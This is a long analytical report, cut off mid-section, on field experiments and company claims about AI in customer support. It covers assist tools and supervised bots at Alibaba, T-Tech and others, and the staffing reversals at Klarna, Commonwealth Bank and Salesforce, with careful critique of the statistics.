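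A very quick reply from a human agent could even do harm when the company's support bot had just failed to understand a customer, because the customer then suspected that the agent was another bot. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that longer delays helped rebuild trust in these conversations. Agents were also slightly less likely to use the tool's suggestions after a bot had failed, perhaps because they trusted the AI less or expected the customer to trust it less.

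Evidence on customer satisfaction at the software company is mixed. Savchuk reported that customers were happier, based on surveys and the text of the chats, but Ni and colleagues read the published paper as finding little average change in satisfaction or resolution rates. Customers became more polite. They asked for a manager 25% less often, and agents with the tool were 8.6% less likely to quit, according to CMSWire. Replacing an agent costs $10,000 to $20,000, so lower turnover could save a company a lot of money even if chats got no shorter.

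Effects on agents may depend on their other work, though. In a companion study, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI improved the mood of agents who handled only chats but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels.

### Who gains

New and weaker agents gained most in all three studies. At the software company, resolutions per hour rose by about a third for the least skilled agents. With the tool, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with six months' experience who lacked it. The most skilled agents gained almost nothing. In the working paper, their handle time did not change and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. The later version reports that they became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

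Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the explanation that the tool passes on habits that the best agents already have. Keegan noted that the tool helped most with moderately rare problems, whose answers an agent might not have come across before.

The most striking figure, a 70.3% cut in reply time, comes from the meal delivery company. It is an estimate for a hypothetical brand new agent, from a statistical model that relates the gain to experience. Zhang and Narayandas also split their agents at the median of 190 days in the job, and found that reply times fell by about 36% for the less experienced half and 28% for the more experienced half. New agents do gain more, but the 70% figure would overstate the gain in a business case for a whole team.

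Ni and colleagues divided Alibaba's agents into five groups by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial.

| Group, by earlier rating | Chats with a suggestion used | Effect of access on chat length | Effect of access on rating | Actual change in rating, agents with the tool | Effect of access on repeat contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | −5.7% | +0.81 | +0.80 | 0.0 |
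| Second | 25.3% | −1.6%* | +0.19 | +0.26 | −0.1* |
| Middle | 21.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.2* |
| Fourth | 18.0% | +0.3%* | −0.02* | +0.03 | −0.3* |
| Top | 18.3% | +1.3%* | −0.28 | −0.16 | +0.9 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero; nor is the 0.0 in the first row.

Taken at face value, the results show that the tool helped the weakest agents a great deal and made the best ones worse. Ni and colleagues suggest that it disrupted how top agents handled several chats at once. When these agents used it, they spent about 27% longer away from each customer, usually to start on another customer's problem, and took 9% longer to reply. Their customers were also more likely to return within ten minutes.

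The researchers checked several other explanations and found little support for them. Top agents handled a similar mix of problems and received equally accurate suggestions. They used the tool less than weaker agents did, spent no longer deciding whether to accept a suggestion, and had no more chats open than top agents without the tool.

However, the rating effects in the table are probably too large at both ends. An agent's earlier rating was based on about 37 scores on average, and individual scores vary so much that chance alone could easily move the rating by 0.3 points. Some agents were in the lowest group because of bad luck and some were in the top group because of good luck, so their ratings would have moved back toward the average without any tool.

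Comparing each group with agents of the same rank who lacked the tool would remove this effect. Ni and colleagues say they made this comparison, but the regression they report has no separate time trend for each rank. The table also suggests that they did not make the adjustment. For the lowest-ranked agents, the estimated effect almost equals the actual change. For the top-ranked agents, ratings fell by 0.16 and the estimated effect is −0.28, which would require top agents without the tool to have improved by roughly 0.12 in the same weeks. If chance had put some of them in the top group, their ratings should have fallen.

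Some of the weakest agents' gain and some of the top agents' loss would therefore probably have happened without the tool. The evidence of disrupted work is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on the same ranking and the overall increase in time away from the customer is only marginally significant. I would not conclude from this trial alone that a tool harms top agents, although the small declines in quality at the software company also suggest harm.

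The evidence that newcomers gain more is stronger. Time in the job isn't a noisy score, so sorting agents by it doesn't create this problem. The pattern also appeared at both the software company and the meal delivery company.

Some of newcomers' gains seem to last. Brynjolfsson and Li report that during occasional outages of the software company's tool, agents who had been using it still outperformed agents who never had. This suggests they had learned from its suggestions instead of just sending them. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), agents followed about 38% of suggestions, and those who followed more of them learned faster, even when the tool was unavailable. Keen agents might both use a tool more and learn faster without it, so the outages are better evidence of learning from the tool.

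If the tool mainly speeds up learning, its value to a company depends on staff turnover. A team that replaces most of its agents every year keeps getting the benefit, while a stable team gets much of it only once. Top agents supply the examples the tool is trained on but gain little in return. Brynjolfsson told Savchuk that a smart company would make sure to pay and keep them.

### Why 15% and 1.1% can both be right

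Part of the gap comes from a difference in measures. Alibaba's 1.1% covers only the length of a chat, and the software company's figure for chat length is 8.5%, so using the same measure for both removes almost half of the gap.

Partial use explains less of the gap between the two companies' results than it seems to. Alibaba's 1.1% is the effect of giving agents access to the AI, and the effect of using it is 4.1%. But the software company's 8.5% is also an effect of access, and its agents ignored most suggestions, so adjusting only Alibaba's figure would make the comparison unfair. The two usage rates are not directly comparable, because the software company's counts suggestions and Alibaba's counts chats.

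More of the difference probably comes from the kind of work agents do. In an average Alibaba chat, identifying the problem takes 36 seconds, or under 8% of the chat. A tool that did this instantly would shorten the chat by less than 8% unless it also sped up the later steps, which can include waiting for a seller to approve a refund. In a 40-minute chat about business software, finding the answer may be most of the job, and an 8.5% cut saves more than three minutes.

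Alibaba's agents also had more help to begin with, so the new tool had to improve on a stronger starting point. A panel beside the chat showed the customer's orders and previous contacts, and agents could search a library of ready-made replies and standard procedures by keyword. A simple bot had already handled some of the easiest requests.

The gap is more surprising because all the agents in Alibaba's trial were fairly new, and new agents gain most in other studies. The effect might have grown in a longer trial, since agents' use of the tool was still rising when the four weeks ended.

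The 15% estimate may also be somewhat too high, because managers at the software company may have given the tool first to agents who were already improving quickly. I think this is unlikely to account for most of the effect, because agents' productivity rose sharply after they got the tool.

Brynjolfsson called the results "huge numbers" and told Savchuk that companies are often happy with productivity gains of 1% or 2% from new information technology. By that standard, Alibaba's result is ordinary and the software company's is exceptional. A retailer whose agents mostly handle refunds under fixed rules should expect a gain closer to Alibaba's. A company with long, varied technical contacts and many new agents has better reason to hope for 15%.

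### Two other tests

Fouarge and colleagues studied AI that advises trainers instead of agents. At a large European financial company, trainers used to pick three calls per agent to review before each coaching session. Trainers for two teams began receiving AI-generated data on every call in May 2023, and trainers for two more teams did in July. The data included how long the agent spoke, how long the customer was on hold and the agent's use of filler words. The agents never saw the tool, which only sorted calls into categories that the company had defined and was not generative AI.

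Average handle time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%, in the researchers' preferred estimate. Agents with little experience improved by 17% and more experienced agents by 7%. The newer agents mostly saved time by putting customers on hold less, while the others spoke more concisely.

This is close to the 8.5% cut in chat time at the software company, although the AI took no part in the calls. It strengthens the idea that much of an assist tool's benefit comes from teaching. However, the evidence is weaker than 180,000 calls would suggest, because the company assigned the tool to whole teams and there were only five, each with its own trainer. The effect of a trainer having a good year would be hard to separate from the effect of the tool. Many of the comparison agents were also more experienced and did not take the standard training, although the estimates held up when the researchers left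 them out.

Advice work may offer larger gains. Caddy is an AI assistant that the UK government developed with Citizens Advice, a charity whose advisers help people with problems such as debt and housing. Supervisors check its answers before advisers use them. *Caddy*, a summary from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), gives initial results from a randomised trial in which advisers with access were 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's issue. It also reports that 80% of Caddy's answers needed no revision.

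The 1.5 figure is far larger than any effect on resolution in the other studies. But DSIT helped to build the tool, and it gives no starting rate or definition of "resolve". It also gives no sample size, so readers can't judge how informative the result is, even though the trial was randomised. The 80% figure comes from a quality check, not a comparison with advisers who lacked the tool.

### How far the results carry

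Each of the three main studies covers one company that agreed to let researchers in. Such companies may be better run than most, or more confident that their tool works, and either would make the results better than a typical buyer should expect. Alibaba employs two of its study's six authors. This is less worrying because the paper reports a very small saving, no improvement in repeat contacts and harm to top agents. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses apply AI, in 2021, so he has a commercial interest in large effects. The software study's estimates still passed peer review at a leading economics journal.

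None of the studies shows how many fewer agents a company would need. Agents at Alibaba are paid per chat, which delays any saving for the company. At the European financial company, agents could not take more calls than customers made, and the average number of calls per day did not rise. The time saved was available for emails and paperwork. The company saves money only if it hires fewer people as a result.

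The tools are also old. The software company's tool ran on a 2020 model, and Alibaba developed its tool in 2023. Agents would probably use suggestions from better models more often, so access would have a larger effect even if each use saved no more time. Better models might also help experienced agents, who had little to learn from the older tools.

But better text would not remove every limit that these studies found. Alibaba's tool could not approve a refund outside the rules, and the meal delivery company's tool could not stop a warehouse from sending the wrong box. A tool that acts inside the company's systems, as L'Oréal's does, could save time that these tools could not. Alibaba has also tested a more ambitious system, the supervised support bot that Wang and colleagues studied.

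## Field experiments on AI that answers customers itself

In August 2024 Alibaba let a support bot answer some of Taobao's customers under the supervision of human agents, and compared these agents with others who had no bot. Because the bot tried to handle whole chats instead of suggesting replies, the trial is a closer test of claims like Klarna's than any study of assist tools. Wang and colleagues found that the bot made chats 3.2% shorter on average. The chats it finished without human help were 64.6% shorter, and a company would probably have used that figure in a press release.

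### How the trial worked

Alibaba took 647 of its roughly 38,000 support agents and randomly assigned 302 of them, by employee ID, to work with the bot. The other 345 worked without it. The 17-day trial followed two weeks in which neither group had the bot. The two groups handled 680,676 chats over the whole month. One of the paper's five authors works for Alibaba.

Alibaba's software classified incoming chats as suitable for the bot if they involved standard problems with a set procedure. Only 5.8% were suitable, and the rest needed a human agent. The bot used a large language model to work out the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, ask follow-up questions and offer a remedy from the company's standard procedures. Agents in the bot group could watch its chats on a separate screen while they handled the unsuitable chats.

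The software labelled suitable chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the bot with human agents on the same kinds of request. Klarna's published figures don't allow this comparison.

The bot succeeded with a narrow range of problems. Payments accounted for about 73% of the chats it finished alone but only about 7% of all support chats in the trial. After-sales problems accounted for nearly half of all chats but only 3% of those the bot finished alone.

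### How 64.6% shrinks to 3.2%

The bot finished 35% of its chats alone, or about 2% of all chats. To measure the time saved, Wang and colleagues paired each of these with a similar chat that an agent had handled without the bot, matching on factors including the type of problem, the mood of the customer's first message and the agent's past performance. The bot cut the length of these chats by about 48%. The paper reports 64.6% because the researchers measured time on a logarithmic scale and printed the results as percentages, which hardly matters for small effects but exaggerates large cuts.

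Human agents took over the other 65% of the bot's chats. These took longer than similar chats an agent handled from the start, because the customer had already spent time with the bot. On the paper's scale, the delays cancelled more than half of the time the bot saved in the chats it finished. Across all suitable chats, the researchers estimate a cut of 16.8%. Averaging their matched comparisons gives only about 9.5%, so 16.8% may be too high.

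| Chats | Share of all chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot finished alone | 2.0% | −64.6% | −0.6* | −0.858 |
| All suitable chats | 5.8% | −16.8% | +2.3* | −0.412 |
| Unsuitable chats, all handled by human agents | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.2* | +0.091 |
| All chats | 100% | −3.2% | +0.3* | +0.055* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chat lengths are on the paper's scale.

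The suitable chats, 5.8% of the total, got 16.8% shorter, which shortens the average chat by about 1.0%. The unsuitable chats got only 1.8% shorter, but there were so many that they shorten the average by another 1.7%. The combined 2.7% is less than the 3.2% that Wang and colleagues estimate for all chats. They estimated each figure separately from agents' daily averages, and on nearly half of those days an agent had no suitable chats, so the estimates weight the days differently. The gap is also small compared with the margin of error on the 3.2%, about 1.4 points either way.

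More than half of the saving therefore came from chats that the bot did not handle. This part of the result is less certain than the rest, because the data are compatible with a cut of anywhere from 0.4% to 3.2% in the time spent on unsuitable chats. A plausible reason for the cut is that agents in the bot group spent about six seconds less per unsuitable chat attending to other things, which is most of the eight seconds that a 1.8% cut represents.

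Agents in the two groups had the same number of chats open, but that number included the ones the bot was handling. An agent with three open chats, one of them with the bot, was handling only two. If Alibaba had sent that agent another customer to employ fewer people, the speed gain on the other chats would probably have shrunk or disappeared. The company can use each minute the bot frees to serve customers faster or to cut staff, but not both. Alibaba did not save on pay during the trial either, because agents earned the same for a suitable chat whether they or the bot solved it.

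Chat length is also an imperfect measure of agents' work. A chat that the bot finishes takes hardly any of an agent's time, however long it lasts, and in the chats that agents took over, they handled between 43% and 65% of the exchanges, depending on the reason for the takeover. If exchanges are a fair measure of work, the bot removed about half of the agents' work on suitable chats, or 3% of their work overall. This estimate leaves out the time agents spent watching the bot.

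Only 5.8% of Taobao's chats were suitable for the bot, while Klarna says its bot handles two-thirds of its chats. Much of the difference between the two companies therefore comes from how many chats they give the bot. Some of it may also come from how they count chats, because Taobao's older, simpler bot had already dealt with some requests.

### Repeat contacts and ratings

The bot did not detectably change the overall rate of repeat contacts, which was 43%, but suitable chats are such a small share of the total that a problem in them would not show up in the overall rate. Among suitable chats alone, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The bot may well have solved slightly fewer problems than human agents would have.

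Ratings of suitable chats fell by 0.412 points on the five-point scale, while ratings of unsuitable chats rose by 0.091. The average across all chats rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, so a manager who watched only the average would have missed the drop for suitable chats. The rise for unsuitable chats is consistent with agents having more attention to give them. Agents may also have had a financial reason to focus on these chats, since the paper mentions a quality bonus only for them.

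About two-thirds of the total fall in ratings on suitable chats came from chats that the bot finished alone, which a vendor would count as successes. Customers were no more likely to come back after these chats than after matched chats with a human agent, but they rated them 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues think the cause is how the bot communicates. Customers who realise they are talking to a bot may also give it a lower score for the same answer.

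A trial in Hong Kong could help separate these two explanations. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) describes an experiment with a large customer service company in which students play the customers. Each student has 15 conversations with human agents and 15 with an AI agent, without knowing which is which. If the AI scored as well as the human agents, much of the gap at Alibaba could be customers' reaction to knowing they were talking to a bot. The trial was due to end in October 2026.

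### When a human agent takes over

Wang and colleagues distinguished three kinds of takeover, two triggered by Alibaba's software and one by human agents. They compared each kind with matched chats that human agents had handled from the start.

| Reason for the takeover | Share of the bot's chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: request beyond the bot's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4* | −0.007* |
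| Software: frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Agent stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2† | −0.524 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. †Marginally significant. Chat lengths are on the paper's scale.

When human agents took over a chat only because the bot could not help further, the chat took longer, but customers were as satisfied and as likely to have their problem solved as if they had started with a person.

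Agents rarely managed this with frustrated customers. These chats were about 50% longer (40.8% on the paper's scale), the customers were more likely to come back, and their ratings were almost a point lower. Only about one chat in 200 ended this way, but a company that gave its bot more chats would have more such cases.

One reason is that the software's alerts about frustration tended to come towards the end of a chat, after the customer's messages had already become more negative. The human agent handled only 43% of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65% when the request was beyond the bot's abilities.

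Agents also made less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over from the bot with a frustrated customer, compared with 10.0 when the bot had reached its limits. They took the initiative in 44% of the chats with frustrated customers and 57% of the other chats, according to a language model that graded the transcripts. They showed as much empathy in both. The researchers attribute the lower effort to learned helplessness, in which people give up because experience suggests that effort makes no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the paper's authors, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that agents know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

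This is plausible, but the difference in effort is about one message in ten, which seems small next to the fall in ratings. Agents may also have had less to offer, because a frustrated customer has often already heard the remedy that the standard procedure allows, and human agents follow the same procedure.

The figures for frustrated customers probably overstate the damage the bot did. The researchers could match chats only on what they knew at the start, such as the type of problem and the tone of the first message. Some customers who became frustrated with the bot would have become frustrated with anyone, and the matched chats include few such customers. Similarly, the 64.6% cut probably overstates the bot's speed, because the chats it finished were the ones that happened to go smoothly. The averages across all suitable chats don't have this problem.

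When agents stepped in unprompted, chats were only 9.5% longer and repeat contacts fell by 3.2 points, although ratings still dropped by about half a point. These agents usually stepped in early, while the customer was still fairly calm, but they also chose which chats to take and may have picked the ones they knew they could solve. To find out how much timing matters, Alibaba would have to randomise the moment of the takeover.

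*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar randomised test, in which a Chinese consumer lender phoned borrowers who had missed a payment. For a random sample of overdue debts, AI made the calls for the first five days and human callers then took over. For a comparison group, humans made the calls from the start.

By the fifth day, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from borrowers the AI had called. Human callers cut the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Those borrowers were also one to two points more likely to be late with each of their later payments. Here the choice of borrowers can't explain the result. However, asking someone to pay a debt is quite different from answering a question, and the AI callers dated from around 2021.

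*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* provides contrary evidence from the same line of work. In two randomised experiments in loan collection, AI agents that displayed an emotion suited to the situation collected 49% to 94% more than human employees. The borrowers did not know they were dealing with an AI, so customers' reactions may depend on whether they know this as well as on what the AI does.

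Companies could respond to the Alibaba results by employing specialists who only supervise bots and would notice trouble sooner. But they would deal with angry customers all day and might lose touch with ordinary support work, and Lu says they would need extra training, incentives and recognition. The company would also lose the faster handling of unsuitable chats, which produced more than half of the time saving in the trial. Alibaba tested only the mixed job, so the trial doesn't establish which arrangement is better.

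### What the bot replaces

Alibaba compared its bot with human agents. Many other trials compare a bot with something weaker, and their results look better for it.

An early example comes from a large telecommunications company that replaced the recorded menu on its phone lines with AI that understood speech. Researchers call this a natural field experiment because the company made the change as part of its normal business. *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found a lasting drop in customer complaints. Customers also spent longer with the machine and asked for a human agent more often, but both increases were temporary. When the AI misheard people, complaints and requests for a human agent rose.

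The temporary effects suggest that short trials can mislead. Customers needed time to get used to the voice system, and those with complex requests complained less once they had some experience of it. Alibaba's 17-day trial may have covered only this adjustment period. The finding about requests for human agents also changed over time. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, a 2020 working paper on the introduction of the same voice system, had found no significant increase in these requests.

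Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, compared a bot with several alternatives at the same large cross-border online retailer. In September and October 2023, the bot answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything. Sales per shopper were 16.3% higher with the bot than with an automatic message saying that no service was available. They were 3.7% higher with the bot than with human agents, but this difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from about 6% lower to 14% higher.

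The 16.3% therefore mostly measures the value of having anyone to ask. The retailer had used its human agents only for problems after the sale, so the bot did work that nobody had been doing. That is worth money to the retailer but saves no labour, so converting these conversations into full-time equivalents would count jobs that never existed. A bot that passed unresolved questions to human agents did better still, with sales 11.5% above those of human agents alone, but this result is only marginally significant.

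In the most recent test, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues at the technology company T-Tech tested a bot they had built to answer customers' questions about a referral rewards program (*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 2026). For eight days, they randomly assigned conversations to the new bot or the company's existing scripted bot, about 17,500 to each. The new bot closed 80.8% of conversations without a human agent, compared with 63.3% for the old one.

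A company could announce that its AI handles four-fifths of these conversations, although the gain over its old bot was 17.5 percentage points, which is still large. Repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new bot's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old one's.

T-Tech's figures also show that the share of conversations a bot closes can overstate the labour it saves. The share of conversations that reached a human agent fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but agents' time per customer fell by only 30.4%. The conversations that still reached agents must have taken roughly a third longer on average, presumably because the bot had removed the easy ones.

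In an earlier nine-day trial at T-Tech, the researchers trained one version of the bot to match the way human agents present their answers. It closed 78.6% of conversations, 15 points more than the scripted bot, but saved only 11% of agents' time. The version they eventually chose closed 84.4% and saved 28.6%. Comparing only conversations closed would have made the two versions seem much more alike than they were.

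### What better models would change

Alibaba's bot dates from 2024, and AI models have improved a lot since then, so the trial may be weak evidence of what a company could gain from a bot today.

Better models should help most with requests beyond the bot's abilities, which caused human agents to take over 44% of the bot's chats at Alibaba. Better models should also let a company send the bot a wider range of chats. T-Tech's results support this, but they cover one topic and mostly involve giving information, and its bot could look up customer records but not change them.

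Yet much of what stops a bot from solving a problem has little to do with how capable the model is. Stoianov and colleagues checked the factual claims in human agents' replies against the documents and records their bot had access to, and could not fully verify about a quarter of them. Around half of the gaps involved missing or incomplete customer records, and a more capable model can't look up records that the company hasn't connected to it. T-Tech's own much smaller model, trained on past support conversations, closed 84.4% of conversations, compared with 85.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

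Spotting frustrated customers sooner also looks achievable. *Helping Customers in Distress (2026)* describes an AI agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its transfers to a person were correct, and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed a transfer. But automated and human graders agreed only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76% to 92% on more objective criteria. A system set to detect frustration earlier will also transfer some customers whom the bot would have satisfied, which would reduce the time saved.

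It is less clear whether customers will come to rate bots as highly as people. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, 87% thought it essential for companies using generative AI to offer access to a human agent. People can want that option and still be happy with a bot that solves their problem. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta (2026) reports that at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, satisfaction with AI support was within a few percentage points of satisfaction with expert human agents on most of the uses studied. Gupta works for Nubank, but the result suggests that the large gap at Alibaba is not inherent to support bots.

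Improving the bot can also make the human agents' remaining work harder. The lender that Choi and colleagues studied upgraded its AI callers five times. The biggest upgrade raised the amount that the AI collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points, but human callers then collected 3 points less on the sixth day, because the AI had already persuaded the borrowers who were easier to persuade. The total hardly changed. Customer support may differ, since a customer whose question the bot has answered doesn't need an agent. Still, the longer conversations left to T-Tech's agents are a milder version of the same effect.

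For Alibaba, the share of chats the bot may attempt matters more than the share of those it finishes. If 5.8% of chats were still suitable and a better model finished 80% of them instead of 35%, the bot would finish only 4.6% of all chats. If half of all chats were suitable and the bot still finished 35% of them, it would finish 17.5% of all chats. How many chats are suitable depends partly on the model and partly on which decisions the company is willing to let it make. Lu told her school that "the technology is just not there yet" for full automation. T-Tech's bot comes fairly close for simple questions about a bonus scheme. But a bot that could settle after-sales problems, which make up nearly half of Taobao's support chats, would be worth far more to Alibaba than further gains on payment questions.

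## Companies that cut support staff and then changed course

Alibaba kept its human agents throughout its trials, so the results don't show how many it could do without. Companies that cut support staff after introducing AI find this out directly, but they have no comparison group and rarely publish what they learn. Among these companies, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the customer-management software company Salesforce drew most of the attention in 2025.

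| | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company claimed | Bot does the work of 700 agents | Voice bot removes 2,000 calls a week | AI handles about half of support conversations |
| The cut | About 700 fewer outsourced agents needed | 45 jobs, announced but not carried out | From 9,000 support staff to about 5,000 |
| What changed later | Small pilot of directly recruited agents | Bank withdrew the cut and apologised | No reported reversal |
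| Who reported the change | Chief executive | Union, then the bank | – |
| What stayed automated | Bot kept its share of inquiries and grew | Bank's apology covered the jobs, not the bot | Bot still answers customers |

### Klarna's return to human hiring

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its support, and that this had led to "lower quality". In the same interview he announced a recruitment drive so that customers could always speak to a person. The Star also published the interview, as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

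Klarna's recruitment drive had only two new agents working at the time. They logged in remotely when they chose, in what the company's chief executive called "an Uber type of setup". Klarna hoped that agents like these would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it was outsourcing. The plan was therefore to replace one group of human agents with another, and it could have fully succeeded without moving any conversations from the bot to people.

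Klarna's other statements that month support this reading. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quoted a spokesperson: "we're very much still AI-first". Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and the freelance support agents were the only exception. Siemiatkowski expected the company's workforce, excluding outsourced agents, to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. Another spokesperson told CX Dive that the bot still handled two-thirds of inquiries. March (2025) noted in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that the bot's workload had also grown by then.

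It is unclear whether "lower quality" referred to the bot. Most coverage assumed it did, but Siemiatkowski proposed better human support as the remedy. In a podcast interview later that month, he complained that customer service had long relied on outsourced agents with "limited product knowledge" who followed rigid templates. A company that always picks the cheapest outsourcing firm can also end up with poor service. Klarna published no measurements that would settle the question, and its spokesperson was still quoting the favourable figures from the bot's first month.

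According to March, he said that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people do, while customers with complex problems tend to be more satisfied with a skilled agent. He gave no numbers. If he was right, Klarna's claim that satisfaction with the bot was "on par" averaged questions the bot handled well with ones it handled badly. Alibaba's ratings similarly fell on the chats its bot attempted, but the overall average didn't show the drop.

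Siemiatkowski also admitted that Klarna had not been "the best company in the world" at phone menus and help pages before it had the bot, so better help pages might have handled some of the work the bot took over. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately and passed him to human support quickly, and he called it "a filter". A company that already filtered requests well would have gained less from the same bot.

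Klarna's new agents started at 400 kronor, or about $41, presumably an hour, which is nearly twice the median American wage for the job. At that rate, a ten-minute chat costs about $7 in pay alone if the agent handles one customer at a time. The higher pay gives Klarna a stronger reason to keep simple questions with the bot, so the hiring and the automation are compatible. Sacra's analyst note *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* similarly concludes that Klarna was turning human support into a premium service and leaving easy questions to AI.

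Stronger evidence that Klarna was short of agents came in September 2025, when Business Insider, citing three employees, reported that the company had moved people from marketing, engineering and legal teams into customer service. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, adds that managers had first told these employees that their roles were "no longer a priority", and that nobody outside the company knew how many had moved. Klarna may have needed more people to answer customers, or may have been finding work for employees it no longer needed elsewhere. Several hundred transfers would suggest the first explanation, and only ten would suggest the second.

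### The 700 people Klarna did not dismiss

In a simpler version of the story that has spread much further, Klarna dismissed 700 support workers, replaced them with a bot, regretted it and hired them back. The Independent reported in the headline of *Klarna's AI replaced 700 workers* (2025) that the company now wanted some of them back, but later amended the article's timeline. Futurism wrote that Klarna had started "scrambling to hire back" the workers it had dismissed. The story was still circulating in August 2026, with the dismissal of 700 workers in the headline of a Polish article, *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026).

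The story combines three separate events:

1. **Klarna's layoffs in 2022.** The company dismissed about 700 people, or 10% of its staff, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside the Layoffs at Klarna*. Siemiatkowski later told CBS News that the number was around 800, that the cause was a change in investor sentiment and that none of them were customer service agents. The bot launched almost two years later.
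2. **The claim about 700 agents in February 2024.** This was an estimate of the bot's workload and not a count of dismissals. A Klarna spokesperson told Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People* that the company had made no cuts as a result of launching the bot, which was "in no way connected" to the 2022 layoffs.
3. **The pilot in May 2025.** Klarna was recruiting new freelance agents, and the two it had found were not former employees returning to their old jobs.

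Journalists noticed within a day of the 2024 announcement that both figures were about 700, but the match is a coincidence. Klarna made the two figures easy to confuse by expressing the bot's work as a number of people.

Klarna needed hundreds fewer outsourced agents, and some of those it no longer needed may still have lost work. Klarna could not promise that its suppliers would move these agents to other clients, and no supplier has published what happened to them. Reassignment also works only while other clients need more people, so an outsourcing firm has nowhere to send agents if many clients introduce bots in the same year.

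### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union in July 2025 that it would cut 90 jobs. It linked 45 of them to a new AI voice bot on its customer phone line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot triaged incoming calls, and the bank said it had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

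Members of the Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's account. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer phones. When the bank would not share its call data, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

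On August 21 the bank reversed the cut. A spokesperson told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers choose between staying, moving to another job at the bank and leaving with a payment. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), summarising the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded workloads had risen.

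The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bot may have meant 2,000 fewer calls a week than there would have been without it, while the total still rose because customers were calling more often for other reasons. The number of agents the bank needs depends on the total, but the bank seems to have planned its staffing based on the reduction from the bot.

Even if the figure is accurate, 2,000 fewer calls a week is a small saving. If each call takes an agent ten minutes, the bot saved about 330 hours a week, the work of nine or ten full-time agents. The calls would have to average about 47 minutes each to account for all 45 jobs.

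The bot might have saved time in other ways, such as by collecting details before an agent picked up. The bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff, so a 1.5% cut in handle time across all of them would free another 36 jobs, for a total of about 45. A cut of that size is plausible because it is close to the 1.1% effect of Alibaba's assist tool. But 45 jobs are only 1.9% of 2,400, so an increase in work of around 2% would use up the whole saving. Call volumes can easily change by that much in a month, so forecasting demand well was at least as important for the bank as having a good bot.

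The case therefore gives little evidence about how well the bot worked. The bank cancelled the job cuts before the workers had left, so it didn't rehire them, although reporters have often said it did. Fisher wrote that the bank had been flooded with unresolved issues and had acknowledged that empathy could not be automated. Neither claim appears in the bank's statement or the union's account.

The reversal covered only the jobs linked to the bot. The bank has since announced it would cut 176 technology and engineering roles, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*, and denied that the roles were going overseas.

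### Salesforce

Salesforce made the largest claim of the three. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in late August 2025 that he had reduced the company's support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". The company's AI agents, sold as Agentforce, were handling about half of its support conversations, according to KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says*. Benioff said the agents had handled 1.5 million conversations and people about as many, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores, according to Mitchell (2025) in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*.

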